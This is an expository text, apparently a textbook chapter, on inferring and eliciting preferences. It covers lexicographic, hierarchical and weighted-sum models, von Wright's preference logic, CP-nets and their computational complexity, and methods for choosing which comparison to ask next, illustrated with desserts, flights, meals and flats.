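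From widest to narrowest, the model classes are Pareto dominance, weighted sums, hierarchical models and lexicographic models, and each class contains the next. A lexicographic model is a hierarchical model with one criterion per level. Every hierarchical ordering can be written as a weighted sum with very unequal weights. For example, weights of 10,000 on sugar, 100 on fat and 1 on calories rank the desserts exactly as the list "sugar, fat, calories" does. Every weighted sum respects Pareto dominance. A deduction that holds for weighted sums therefore also holds for hierarchical and lexicographic models, but a deduction about lexicographic models may fail in the wider classes.

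Suppose someone says that ice cream is strictly better than apple pie, and that chocolate cake is at least as good as apple pie. Transitivity doesn't determine how she ranks ice cream against cake, because no chain of comparisons leads from one down to the other. Pareto dominance doesn't either, because each dessert is worse than each of the others on at least one criterion.

### The lexicographic answer

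Wilson and colleagues give a greedy algorithm for lexicographic models, meaning one that takes the first acceptable step each time and never goes back. A criterion *settles* a statement if it favours the dessert that the agent prefers and no earlier criterion separates the two. The algorithm starts with an empty list of criteria and works as follows:

1. Add any criterion that contradicts no statement, ignoring statements that the list has already settled.
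2. Repeat until no remaining criterion qualifies.
3. Report that the statements are consistent if the list settles every strict one, and inconsistent otherwise.

In the dessert example, calories can't come first because pie has fewer calories than either of the others. Fat can't come first because pie has less fat than ice cream. Sugar can come first, because ice cream has less sugar than pie, and cake has the same amount as pie. Sugar settles the preference for ice cream over pie, so it no longer matters that ice cream has more fat. Fat can therefore come second, where it settles the preference for cake over pie, and calories come last. This order agrees with every stated preference, so the statements are consistent.

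To test whether she must prefer ice cream to cake, we add the negation, that cake is at least as good as ice cream, to her known preferences. Sugar then can't come first either, because cake has more of it. The algorithm stops with an empty list, which can't produce her strict preference for ice cream over pie. The enlarged set is therefore inconsistent, so under lexicographic models she must strictly prefer ice cream to cake.

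Each new criterion can only add to the settled statements, so a criterion that qualifies now will still qualify later, and the algorithm never has to reconsider a choice. With careful programming, the running time grows in proportion to the number of criteria times the number of statements.

Wilson and colleagues also suggest handling inconsistent statements by turning every unsettled strict statement into a weak one. The list always satisfies the resulting set, but the change can be drastic. In the inconsistent set above, the list is empty, so the program would infer that the agent is indifferent between all three desserts.

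Everyone in the dessert example is supposed to want less sugar. Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, use a greedy method that doesn't need to know in advance which value of a feature the agent likes. They describe flights by airline (KLM or LAN), time (day or night) and class (economy or business). Suppose a traveller makes two statements:

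- KLM by day in economy is better than KLM by night in business.
- KLM by night in business is at least as good as LAN by day in economy.

Six orders of importance and two possible tastes for each feature give 48 lexicographic models that use all three features. Only four of them fit her comparisons. If time came first, the comparison between the two KLM flights would mean that she prefers flying by day, but her other statement would mean the opposite. The same argument rules out class coming first. Airline must therefore come first, and she must prefer KLM. She must also prefer LAN by day in economy to LAN by night in business, although she has never compared two LAN flights.

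### Letting criteria share a level

In a hierarchical model, the person choosing a dessert can add sugar and fat together. A model with only that pair gives totals of 40, 40 and 43, which satisfy both of her statements and tie ice cream with cake, so we can no longer deduce that she strictly prefers ice cream. With at most two criteria per level, six models fit her statements. Ice cream is strictly better than cake in five of them and tied with it in the sixth, so we can deduce only that ice cream is at least as good as cake.

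This holds only if she is allowed to ignore calories. If every criterion has to appear at some level, calories break the tie and the strict preference follows again.

When George and colleagues return to this example, they name calories and sugar as the top pair. This must be a slip, because that pair's totals are 36 for cake and 33 for pie, which contradicts the statement that cake is at least as good as pie. Fat and sugar, the pair in their earlier calculation, satisfy both statements.

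### Weighing the criteria

Under weighted sums, each statement becomes an inequality. If the weights on calories, sugar and fat are c, s and f, then:

- Ice cream is strictly better than pie when c + 4f < 7s.
- Cake is at least as good as pie when c ≤ f.
- Ice cream is strictly better than cake when 7f < 2c + 7s.

The last inequality doesn't follow from the other two, and neither does its opposite. If the weights are 0 for calories, 1 for sugar and 1.5 for fat, the totals are 53 for pie, 52 for ice cream and 48.5 for cake. Both of her statements are true, but cake is better than ice cream. With equal weights, the totals are 53 for pie, 53 for cake and 51 for ice cream, so ice cream is better.

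| Model class | What follows about ice cream and cake | How to check consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Any ordering that respects Pareto dominance | Nothing | Look for cycles that contain a strict arrow |
| Weighted sums | Nothing | Linear programming |
| Hierarchical, at most two criteria per level | Ice cream is at least as good | No fast method known |
| Lexicographic | Ice cream is strictly better | Greedy algorithm |

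Oddly, the hard case falls between two easy ones. A wider class contains more candidates, but its structure can make them easier to search. The weights that satisfy a set of linear inequalities form a single connected region, which linear programming can search efficiently. Hierarchical models do not form such a region, because each way of grouping the criteria is a separate possibility.

### Why shared levels are hard

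Wilson and colleagues prove that deduction is coNP-complete for hierarchical models as soon as two criteria can share a level. Consistency is correspondingly NP-complete. A program can quickly check whether a proposed model fits the statements, but no known method can always quickly find such a model or establish that none exists.

The proof turns a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a set of preferences. The problem is to decide whether variables can each be set to true or false in a way that satisfies every clause in a given list, where a typical clause is "p or not-q or r". In the case of at most two criteria per level, the proof creates a "true" criterion, a "false" criterion and a helper for each variable. The agent then declares two alternatives equally good. One scores 1 on the helper, the other scores 1 on both "true" and "false", and all their other scores are 0.

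These alternatives tie only if the agent ignores all three criteria, or puts the helper on the same level as one of the others and ignores the remaining one. Further statements rule out ignoring all three, so every model assigns "true" or "false" to each variable. One more statement per clause requires the model to include a criterion that makes the clause true. A hierarchical model that fits all the statements therefore gives a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so a fast method for finding such models would also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

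The greedy algorithm fails here because one choice can now rule out another. Once the helper shares a level with "true", it can't share one with "false". If the analyst knows in advance which criteria belong together, this problem disappears, because each group's total can serve as a single criterion in a lexicographic model.

We can't tell from worst-case results how long ordinary problems take. George and colleagues measured this in experiments first published in 2016, comparing a standard commercial solver, working on a fairly simple formulation of the problem, with their own search algorithm. Their algorithm greedily places as many single criteria as it can, then tries larger groups and backtracks when it gets stuck. They proved that it never has to backtrack over the single criteria, which reduces the search.

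The experiments used randomly generated problems because real data were lacking. Each problem had 25 alternatives, scored from 0 to 5 on 10 to 50 criteria, and between 10 and 50 statements, about half of them strict. All the statements agreed with one fixed ranking of the alternatives so that no problem contained a cycle. Any number of criteria could share a level.

With 10 criteria and 10 statements, the solver took 0.22 seconds on average and the search algorithm took about 0.01 seconds. With 15 of each, the solver took 220 seconds and the search algorithm still took 0.01 seconds. With 20 criteria and 15 statements, the solver averaged more than eleven hours and the search algorithm 0.3 seconds. Remembering which groups of criteria had led to dead ends did not make the search algorithm usefully faster.

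The search algorithm also slowed sharply as the number of criteria grew. For 20 statements, its average time rose from 0.4 seconds with 20 criteria to 9 seconds with 25, three minutes with 30 and 36 minutes with 35. With 35 criteria and 50 statements, it averaged about seven and a half hours, though over only five problems. But adding criteria sometimes made problems easier. With only 10 statements, the average fell from 15 seconds for 30 criteria to 0.005 seconds for 35, probably because a lexicographic model often fits when there are many criteria and few statements, and the greedy stage finds it immediately.

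Inconsistent problems seem to be the slow ones, since the algorithm has to rule out every possibility before it can report that nothing fits. This is a problem for deduction, which confirms a conclusion by finding an inconsistency. However, the random data may exaggerate the difficulty. The ranking behind the statements was unrelated to the criteria, whereas real people presumably care about some of the criteria an analyst chooses.

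### Stronger assumptions and false conclusions

Assuming a narrower class of models allows more conclusions, but they can be wrong if the assumption is false. Suppose a person weighs pie, ice cream and cake at 0, 1 and 1.5. She truthfully says that ice cream is better than pie and that cake is at least as good as pie. A program that assumes lexicographic preferences will find her statements consistent and deduce that she prefers ice cream to cake, when she actually prefers cake. The consistency check does not detect this error because it can reject an assumption only if her statements contradict it.

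The assumptions matter even more when the alternatives involve money. Suppose Dana prefers a £900-a-month flat 20 minutes from work to an £800-a-month flat 30 minutes away.

- Under Pareto dominance, this tells the program about other flats only if they are at least as good as the £900 flat, or no better than the £800 one, on both criteria.
- Under weighted sums, she would pay an extra £100 to save ten minutes whatever the rent, so she must also prefer £2,000 and 20 minutes to £1,900 and 30 minutes. This is false if she can't afford £2,000.
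- Under lexicographic models, travel time must come first, so she would pay any rent at all to save one minute. This is surely false.

Wilson and colleagues describe inference from hierarchical models as "adventurous", but defend it as useful when the agent has given little information. Users soon tire of answering questions, and a recommender system has to cut thousands of products down to a few. This defence is reasonable for a recommender, whose user can see a bad suggestion and reject it, but much weaker for a program that signs leases. Such a program could at least record the widest model class in which each of its conclusions holds, and act only on the conclusions that don't depend on the most doubtful assumptions.

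### Best in some orderings, best in all

A program that has to pick one alternative doesn't need the whole ranking. Wilson and George call an alternative *possibly optimal* if it is best, or tied for best, in at least one ordering that fits the statements, and *necessarily optimal* if it is best or tied for best in all of them.

We can test both properties by checking consistency. To test whether flat A is possibly optimal, we add the statements that A is at least as good as each of the other flats and check once whether the enlarged set is consistent. To test whether A is necessarily optimal, we have to deduce each of those statements separately. If Dana's orderings are unrestricted, A, D, E and F are all possibly optimal and none is necessarily optimal.

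For the desserts, the answer depends on the model class:

| Model class | Possibly optimal | Necessarily optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | Ice cream | Ice cream |
| Hierarchical, at most two criteria per level | Ice cream, cake | Ice cream |
| Weighted sums | Ice cream, cake | None |

Cake is possibly optimal under hierarchical models only because of the tie in the model that adds sugar and fat and ignores calories. Ties can make this category almost useless, because if an agent has made only weak statements, an ordering that ties all the alternatives fits them, and every alternative is possibly optimal. Wilson and George therefore also define a *possibly strictly optimal* alternative, which in some ordering that fits must rank above every other alternative except those that tie with it in all such orderings. Cake is possibly strictly optimal under weighted sums but not under hierarchical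 models.

An alternative can also survive every comparison with a single rival and still never be best. Suppose Dana considers three more flats:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Minutes to work |
|---|---|---|
| G | £800 | 45 |
| H | £1,100 | 33 |
| J | £1,300 | 15 |

Under weighted sums, H beats G only if cutting the journey by a minute is worth more than £25 a month to her, and it beats J only if that minute is worth less than about £11. A program that compares flats two at a time will keep H, because H can beat each rival separately. But both conditions can't hold at once, so H can't beat both rivals and is not possibly optimal.

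This can't happen if the model class contains every complete ordering, because any flat that no single rival is certain to beat is then best in some completion. The program therefore discards H because it assumes weighted sums, not because of anything Dana has said. If she dislikes both high rents and long journeys enough to want a compromise, she may choose H.

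## Conditional and all-else-equal statements

The tests so far apply to statements about two fully described alternatives, but people usually talk about features. Dana is more likely to say that she wants a balcony than to rank flat A against flat B. One remark about balconies could apply to many pairs of flats, and a program has to decide which pairs the remark covers before it can check consistency or deduce anything.

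The same difficulty arises with the earlier example of someone who prefers a dog to a cat. Her preference may be about having only one of them, or about getting a dog when she already has a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists another possibility, that she has a dog and would rather not add a cat. Someone who wants as many pets as possible would gladly get a dog if she had a cat, but would just as gladly get a cat if she had a dog.

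### Von Wright's principles

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed rules for such statements in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) sets out his five principles, two of which are the familiar requirements that strict preference is transitive and never runs in both directions. The principle of *expansion* deals with the dog and the cat. If p and q are states of affairs, then

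p ≻ q if and only if (p and not q) ≻ (q and not p).

Von Wright arrived at this by asking what the preference would mean to people in different situations. Someone with both animals would rather lose the cat than the dog. Someone with only a dog would rather keep it than exchange it for a cat, and someone with only a cat would gladly exchange it for a dog. Someone with neither would rather get a dog than a cat. All four people are comparing a dog alone with a cat alone, so it makes no difference which animals they start with. A cat owner who wants to add a dog has to say instead that having both animals is better than having only the cat.

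A principle of *distribution* covers statements containing "or". If someone prefers a dog or a rabbit to a cat or a parrot, they must also prefer a dog without a cat or parrot to a cat without a dog or rabbit. The same must hold for the other three pairings.

The principle of *amplification* concerns everything the speaker left out. For any state of affairs r that the statement doesn't mention,

p ≻ q if and only if (p and r) ≻ (q and r), and (p and not r) ≻ (q and not r).

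If r means having a garden, someone who prefers a dog to a cat must prefer the dog both with a garden and without one. The principle applies to each unmentioned feature, so with ten yes/no features, a single statement becomes 1,024 comparisons, each holding all ten fixed.

These principles allow new deductions. Suppose someone would rather have a dog than not, and would rather not have a cat than have one. It follows that she prefers a dog to a cat:

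- She prefers having a dog whether or not she has a cat, so a dog alone ≻ neither animal.
- She prefers not having a cat whether or not she has a dog, so neither animal ≻ a cat alone.
- By transitivity, a dog alone ≻ a cat alone, which by expansion means that a dog ≻ a cat.

Amplification works only if r is absent from the original statement. If r is "having a dog", the principle would require having a dog and no dog to be better than having a cat and no dog, which makes no sense. Logicians normally want to be able to substitute any statement for a letter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the reason few later systems include amplification.

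### Comparing sets of situations

"A balcony is better than no balcony" compares two sets of flats. Logicians use the term *preference lifting* for turning a ranking of single situations into a ranking of sets, and there are several ways to do it. Suppose Dana and her friend Eli each rank four flats that differ only in noise and in having a balcony:

- Dana: quiet with balcony ≻ quiet without ≻ noisy with balcony ≻ noisy without
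- Eli: quiet with balcony ≻ quiet without ≻ noisy without ≻ noisy with balcony

Eli thinks a balcony door on a noisy street just lets in more noise. Whether he prefers flats with balconies depends on the reading:

| Reading of "a balcony is better than no balcony" | True of Dana? | True of Eli? |
|---|---|---|
| Every flat with a balcony is better than every flat without | No | No |
| For every flat without a balcony, there is a better one with a balcony | Yes | Yes |
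| The best flat with a balcony is at least as good as the best without, and likewise for the worst | Yes | No |
| Every flat with a balcony is better than an otherwise identical flat without | Yes | No |

The every-against-every reading would let a program rank any two flats when only one has a balcony, but few people have preferences that strong. A much weaker reading requires only that each flat without a balcony is worse than some flat with one. In a complete ordering of finitely many flats, this is true exactly when the best flat with a balcony beats the best one without. A program could then deduce that the agent's favourite flat has a balcony, but not which of two particular flats to choose. Comparing the worst flats as well would reveal Eli's dislike of noisy balconies, but it still wouldn't rank any particular pair.

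The all-else-equal reading does rank particular pairs, without requiring a balcony to matter more than noise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Benthem, Girard and Roy argued in 2009 that von Wright meant this reading, and that it is the every-against-every reading applied only to situations that match in other respects.

### What has to be equal

The Latin phrase *ceteris paribus* can mean "all else being equal" or "all else being normal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, *ceteris paribus*, but not when the red is poisoned and the white isn't.

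Suppose a man says he prefers red wine to white. If he means "all else being equal", poison is one of the features held fixed. His preference then covers a choice between two safe wines and also between two poisoned ones, which he may never have thought about, but not between poisoned red and safe white. If he means "all else being normal", his preference covers only ordinary circumstances, in which neither wine is poisoned. A program using this reading needs a model of what is normal, and may have to withdraw a conclusion when there is evidence that a bottle is unusual.

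The equality reading is easier to compute with, but someone still has to choose what to hold equal. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant better than any square table of similar height, wood, finish and price. But a round table can't match a square one in every other respect. If both are a metre across, the round one has about 21% less surface area.

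In 1994, Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman proposed treating situations as equivalent relative to a context and ignoring comparisons between situations that aren't equivalent. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy instead listed the things to hold equal in the statement itself. With both methods, the analyst must still choose what to hold equal, but the choice is explicit.

### Conditional preference networks

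Many preferences hold only under some condition, such as a preference for white wine when eating fish. Boutilier and colleagues represent all-else-equal preferences of this kind with a *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, which has three parts:

- *Variables* are the features of the alternatives, each with a finite list of possible values.
- The *parents* of a variable are the other variables that affect which of its values the agent prefers. An arrow runs from each parent to the variable.
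- A *preference table* for each variable ranks its values, without ties, for every combination of its parents' values.

An *improving change* gives one variable a better value according to its table and leaves the other variables unchanged. An ordering satisfies the network if every improving change leads to an alternative that the ordering ranks strictly higher. In a network without circular dependence, one alternative ranks above another in every ordering that satisfies the network exactly when a series of improving changes leads from the worse to the better. This is the earlier rule about following strict arrows, except that improving changes follow the arrows backwards.

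The network is useful because it is compact. Twenty yes/no features describe 1,048,576 alternatives, and more than ten million pairs differ in exactly one feature. If no feature depends on another, twenty lines of tables cover all those pairs. Dependence makes the tables longer, since a feature with k yes/no parents needs 2ᵏ lines.

Consider a diner with these preferences, adapted from an example by Boutilier and colleagues:

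| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | Always | Fish ≻ meat |
| Wine | With fish | White ≻ red |
| Wine | With meat | Red ≻ white |

Suppose she starts with meat and white wine. Changing the wine to red is an improvement, because she prefers red with meat. Changing the meat to fish is then an improvement, because she always prefers fish. Finally, changing the wine back to white is an improvement, because she now has fish. This series includes all four meals, so only one ordering satisfies the network:

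fish with white ≻ fish with red ≻ meat with red ≻ meat with white.

Suppose a diner says that she prefers fish to meat, all else equal, and that she prefers white wine with fish and red with meat. Her preference for fish must hold with every wine, including red, so she prefers fish with the wrong wine to meat with the right one, although she never said that the main course mattered more than the wine. Boutilier and colleagues point out that going against a preference about a parent (here, the main course) is always worse than going against one about its child (the wine). If she would choose meat when the only wine is red, she shouldn't have stated her preference for fish without a condition.

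Now suppose she also prefers cake to ice cream, whatever else she is having. The eight possible dinners form 28 pairs, and the network ranks 22 of them. It doesn't rank fish, white wine and ice cream against fish, red wine and cake, because she hasn't said whether the right wine matters more than the right dessert. It doesn't even rank her favourite combination of main course and wine with ice cream against her least favourite combination with cake. Fourteen orderings without ties satisfy the network.

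Conditions can make more deductions possible. If three yes/no features are all independent, a network ranks only 19 of the 28 pairs of alternatives. In another dinner described by Boutilier and colleagues, the preferred soup depends on the main course and the preferred wine depends on the soup, and the network ranks 27 pairs. It ranks more because a feature whose best value depends on another feature can change back and forth during a series of improvements, as the wine did above, while an independent yes/no feature can improve only once. These extra changes connect more alternatives.

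That network leaves one pair of meals unranked. The diner prefers meat to fish as a main course, fish soup before a meat main course, and red wine with vegetable soup. One meal in the pair is meat, vegetable soup and white wine, which goes against her preferences about soup and wine. The other is fish, vegetable soup and red wine, which goes against only her preference about the main course. The main course has priority over either the soup or the wine alone, but the network doesn't determine whether it outweighs both together.

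### Preferences that depend on each other

Suppose the diner has no preference between fish and meat, but still wants white wine with fish and red with meat. This sounds reasonable, yet it is inconsistent under the all-else-equal reading. If she is indifferent between fish and meat whichever wine she has, then

fish with white ≻ fish with red ~ meat with red ≻ meat with white ~ fish with white,

which is a cycle with two strict preferences. She probably means that she doesn't mind what she eats as long as the wine matches. A program that held the wine fixed would be wrong to call her irrational.

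We can represent a preference for matching by making each feature a parent of the other. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) describes a diner who prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and who also prefers red wine if the dish is meat and white if it is fish. These preferences are consistent. The diner prefers either matching meal to either mismatched one, and the network doesn't rank the two matching meals against each other.

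A network can produce these preferences only if it has circular dependence. Of the 24 ways to rank four meals without ties, 16 satisfy some network without circular dependence. The other eight put both matching meals at the top or both at the bottom. Ruling out circular dependence is therefore an assumption about the model class, and it can be false.

Circular dependence can also make a network inconsistent. In another example from Goldsmith and colleagues, two yes/no features depend on each other in opposite ways. We might imagine a host deciding whether to invite Ana and Ben. Ben enjoys parties only when Ana is there, and Ana enjoys them only when Ben isn't. The host therefore prefers to invite Ben if Ana is coming and not otherwise, and prefers to invite Ana if Ben is not coming and not otherwise. If both are on the list, improving changes lead to these guest lists in turn:

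1. Ben only, because Ana would rather avoid him.
2. Neither, because Ben won't enjoy himself without Ana.
3. Ana only, because Ben is no longer coming.
4. Both, because Ben enjoys parties with Ana.

The host is back at the start, and every step was a strict improvement, so no ordering satisfies the network. Each table is complete and consistent, so checking the tables separately doesn't reveal the problem.

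### Easy and hard questions about networks

A network without circular dependence is always consistent if its tables contain no ties. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by constructing an ordering. They choose a feature with no parents, group the alternatives by its value, and order the groups from best to worst. They then do the same within each group, using a feature whose parents they have already used, until no features remain.

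The best alternative is also easy to find. A program goes through the features, parents before children, and assigns each one its best value given the values already chosen. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of features. The method also works when some values are fixed in advance. If the kitchen has only meat, the program sets the main course to meat and then chooses red wine.

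Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that displays medical records in this way. A doctor specifies how each part of a record should appear, depending on how the other parts appear. If the viewer zooms in on a hidden scan, for example, the system keeps that choice fixed and rearranges the X-ray and notes to suit it.

This method can't always choose from a list of alternatives. If the diner's favourite dinner has sold out, she may be left with fish with white wine and ice cream, or fish with red wine and cake, and her network doesn't rank these two dinners. A program can still quickly sort a list into *some* order that agrees with the network. This may be enough for a shop displaying products, but the order will include comparisons the customer never made.

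Testing whether one alternative must beat another is harder. The results below are for yes/no features, and those for networks without circular dependence also assume a fixed limit on the number of parents:

| Shape of the network | Difficulty of testing whether one alternative beats another |
|---|---|
| Tree, in which each feature has at most one parent | Time grows with the square of the number of features |
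| Polytree, which has no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows | Polynomial time |
| At most one directed route between any two features | NP-complete |
| Any network, including those with circular dependence | PSPACE-complete |

Boutilier and colleagues proved the results for networks without circular dependence, and Goldsmith and colleagues proved the result for general networks. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. A computer can solve them with a modest amount of memory, but every known method can take an enormous amount of time. Testing whether a general network is consistent is also PSPACE-complete. The earlier cycle test is fast relative to the number of alternatives, but in these networks that number doubles with every yes/no feature.

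Part of the difficulty is that an improving change can lead to a dead end. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, someone prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. He prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. Suppose we want to know whether he prefers a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt to a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. Starting from the second outfit, we can improve the jacket and then the shirt, which proves that he prefers the first. If we improve the trousers first, we can't reach the first outfit, because its trousers are white and changing them back would never be an improvement. A program may have to try many sequences of changes before it finds one that works, and some sequences are very long.

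Goldsmith and colleagues prove their result by translating planning problems into preference networks. In a planning problem, a program looks for actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal, and each action is possible only under certain conditions. An action that changes one feature becomes a preference for that feature's new value under the same conditions. A plan then exists exactly when the network implies that the goal is preferred to the starting situation, so a fast method for checking such preferences would also be a fast method for planning.

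### Statements about partial descriptions

Wilson and George make consistency easier to test by assuming lexicographic preferences. In their language, a speaker can compare partial descriptions and specify which other features to hold equal. The remaining features can differ freely.

For their flights, which differ in airline, time and class, "KLM is better than LAN" could have any of these meanings:

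| Features held equal | Meaning | What follows about importance |
|---|---|---|
| Time and class | A KLM flight beats a LAN flight at the same time and in the same class | Nothing |
| Class | Any KLM flight beats any LAN flight in the same class | Airline matters more than time |
| None | Any KLM flight beats any LAN flight | Airline matters most |

The language therefore includes the all-else-equal reading, the every-against-every reading and others in between. Suppose a traveller says that she prefers any KLM flight to any LAN flight in the same class, and that she prefers LAN in business to KLM in economy at the same time of day. The first statement means that she prefers KLM and cares more about airline than time. The second means that she prefers business and cares more about class than airline, so class matters most to her. A program can deduce the whole order of importance from these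 two statements, but not her preferred time of day.

A CP-net can't represent either statement directly, because both compare flights that differ in more than one feature. If the traveller said only that, all else being equal, she preferred KLM to LAN and business class to economy, a CP-net would not rank LAN in business against KLM in economy.

Wilson and George show how to test in polynomial time whether a set of statements in their language is consistent. The method is again greedy, and for n features with at most d values each, it needs at most about n² × d! checks per statement. For ten yes/no features and twenty statements, that is at most about 4,000 checks.

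The drawback is a much narrower class of models. In these lexicographic models, the agent ranks the values of each feature in the same way whatever the other features are. The language can express a preference for white wine with fish and a preference for red with meat, but no model satisfies both. A program using it would report that a diner with both preferences was inconsistent, even though a CP-net can represent them.

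### Leaving out the condition

A program can also miss a condition entirely. Suppose it has observed the diner's choice of wine only when she was eating fish, and she always chose white. It records that she prefers white to red whatever she eats, and that she prefers fish to meat. The mistake does no harm while fish is available, because fish with white wine is the best meal in both the correct network and the program's. When the fish runs out, the program orders meat with white wine, which is her least favourite of the four meals.

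A consistency check won't detect this error, because all her choices so far fit both networks. If she later chooses red wine with meat, the program will have recorded a preference for white over red and another for red over white. It may then treat these as a contradiction and discard one of two accurate observations.

Under von Wright's amplification principle, the program would have been right to apply the diner's stated preference for white wine to every main course, and the diner would have been wrong to leave out the condition. But people often omit conditions that happen to be true when they speak. If Dana has been looking only at buildings with lifts, she might say she prefers high floors to low ones. A program that took this literally could sign for a fifth-floor flat in a building without a lift.

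The opposite mistake is to treat every circumstance as a condition. If ten other yes/no features could each affect the diner's choice of wine, the table for wine would have 1,024 lines, and each of her choices would fill in only one. The program would avoid unjustified conclusions, but it would learn almost nothing about meals not in its data.

A program can reduce both risks by recording the circumstances of each statement and checking which circumstances have never varied. All the diner's observed wine choices were with fish, and all Dana's remarks about floors concerned buildings with lifts. Asking the diner which wine she would like with meat would have revealed the missing condition.

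## Choosing which comparison to ask for next

Dana's four statements leave nine pairs of flats open, but the program needs to ask only two questions to find her favourite before signing a lease. B and C can't be her favourite, and D and E are equally good, so the program can ask whether she prefers A or D and then ask her to compare the winner with F. Her two answers won't be enough to rank all six flats.

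### How many answers a ranking needs

Ten alternatives have 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings without ties. When a program asks which of two alternatives is better, at least one of the two answers leaves half or more of the remaining rankings possible. In the worst case, the program needs at least log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 answers to find the full ranking, so it must ask at least 22 questions.

A simple method called binary insertion comes close to this bound. It compares each new alternative with the middle of the ranking so far, then with the middle of the half where the new one belongs, and so on until it finds the right place.

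| Alternatives | Pairs | Fewest answers that can guarantee a ranking | Most that binary insertion needs | Answers needed to find only the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 22 or more | 25 | 9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 or more | 573 | 99 |

Finding only the best alternative takes n − 1 answers because each answer rules out only one alternative. All these counts are for an agent whose preferences are transitive and who answers every comparison correctly.

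### Using what the alternatives have in common

A narrower model class contains fewer rankings, so it takes fewer answers to find the right one. Suppose some flats differ only in location, and Dana wants to live as near as possible to a place the program doesn't know. If she prefers one flat to another, the place must be on the preferred flat's side of the line midway between the two. The lines for all the pairs divide the map into regions, and each region corresponds to one ranking.

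Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study this problem in any number of dimensions. By the formula they use, ten flats on a map have only 916 possible rankings, which lowers the minimum number of answers from 22 to 10. A hundred flats have about 12 million possible rankings, which lowers the minimum from 525 to 24. For n alternatives in d dimensions, the number of rankings grows in proportion to n²ᵈ, so the minimum is roughly 2d log₂ n.

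Their method takes the alternatives in random order and compares each new one with those before it. It asks a question only if the earlier answers and the known positions leave the result open. As the region containing Dana's place shrinks, fewer lines cross it, so the program can infer most answers. If all the rankings are equally likely, the average number of questions is at most a constant multiple of d log n. In simulations with 100 objects in up to 100 dimensions, the method never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum. But some layouts are much worse and can require n − 1 questions even on a flat map.

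Choosing pairs at random loses almost all of this advantage. To identify Dana's region, the program has to ask about the pairs whose lines form its borders, and a random selection is likely to miss one. Jamieson and Nowak prove that a program choosing at random would need to ask about nearly every pair to be reasonably sure of finding the ranking.

A program can also learn a conditional preference network with few questions. Suppose a dinner has twenty features with two options each, the diner is never indifferent between the two options, and her preference on each feature depends on at most one other feature, called its parent. To learn about wine, the program asks whether she prefers white or red with one particular dinner, then asks again with every other feature changed. If her answer stays the same, her preference in wine has no parent. If it reverses, one of the other 19 features is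 the parent, and the program can find it by changing about half of the remaining candidates at a time. This takes at most five more questions, so seven questions per feature, or 140 in all, are enough to learn the whole network.

The method depends on the limit on parents. If the diner wants white wine when the starter and main course match and red when they don't, changing both courses leaves her answer the same, and the program wrongly concludes that neither matters. Without a limit, it would have to ask about all 524,288 combinations of the other features to be certain about wine.

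### Asking the most informative question

A program using *expected information gain* asks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Take the agent who said only that a ≻ b and c ≻ d, and suppose that the six remaining rankings are equally likely. In three of them a beats c, so asking about a and c will leave three rankings whatever the answer, a gain of one bit, which is the most a yes/no answer can provide. In five of the six a beats d, so asking about a and d would probably rule out just one ranking, and the expected gain is 0.65 bits. The program should ask about a and c, or about b and d, which also splits the rankings evenly.

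If answers can contain errors, an unpredictable answer is not always informative. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the general formula:

gain = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the agent's preferences).

If Dana is equally likely to choose either of two flats under every hypothesis about her preferences, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero. If she would instead choose A with 90% probability under half the hypotheses and D with 90% probability under the other half, her answer is just as hard to predict, but the gain is 0.53 bits. The program should therefore look for comparisons where Dana probably has a clear preference that it can't yet predict.

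*Fisher information* measures how much an answer helps to estimate an unknown quantity precisely. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability p that an agent prefers one alternative to another depends on the difference between their hidden scores, and one answer provides p(1 − p) units of information about that difference. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 90% and about 0.01 when p is 99%.

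When the scores are weighted sums of features, the program also has to consider which weights it knows least about. A common rule, called D-optimal design, chooses the pair with the largest value of

log(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀΣx).

Here x lists the differences between the two alternatives on each feature, and Σ describes the uncertainty about the weights. xᵀΣx is the variance of the predicted difference in score. If this variance is 4 and p is 50%, an answer reduces it to about 2. If p is 90%, an answer reduces it only to about 2.9. If there is already little doubt that two flats are equally good, xᵀΣx is close to zero and asking about them gains little. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the same approach for reward models, the networks that learn from comparisons to score an AI system's outputs.

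Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that rules of this kind pursue the wrong goal if we only want to know which alternative wins. Suppose the difference between two scores is somewhere between 1 and 5, and the difference between another two is between −0.5 and 0.5. The first difference is more uncertain, but we already know which alternative in that pair wins. Zhao and Jun's rules therefore prioritize pairs that may be nearly tied, and they report that these rules need fewer answers than existing methods on real and synthetic data. This priority makes sense if we want to predict every comparison correctly, but it can waste questions when Dana is choosing a flat, because mistaking the order of two nearly equal flats does her little harm.

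### Asking only what affects the decision

*Minimax regret* measures how much an agent could lose from a bad recommendation. In the earlier example of flats G, H and J, suppose Dana's answers so far show that cutting her journey by one minute is worth between £10 and £30 a month to her. The program assumes weighted sums.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Minutes to work | Rival that could beat it by most | Largest possible loss per month |
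|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | £800 | 45 | J | £400 |
| H | £1,100 | 33 | J | £340 |
| J | £1,300 | 15 | G | £200 |

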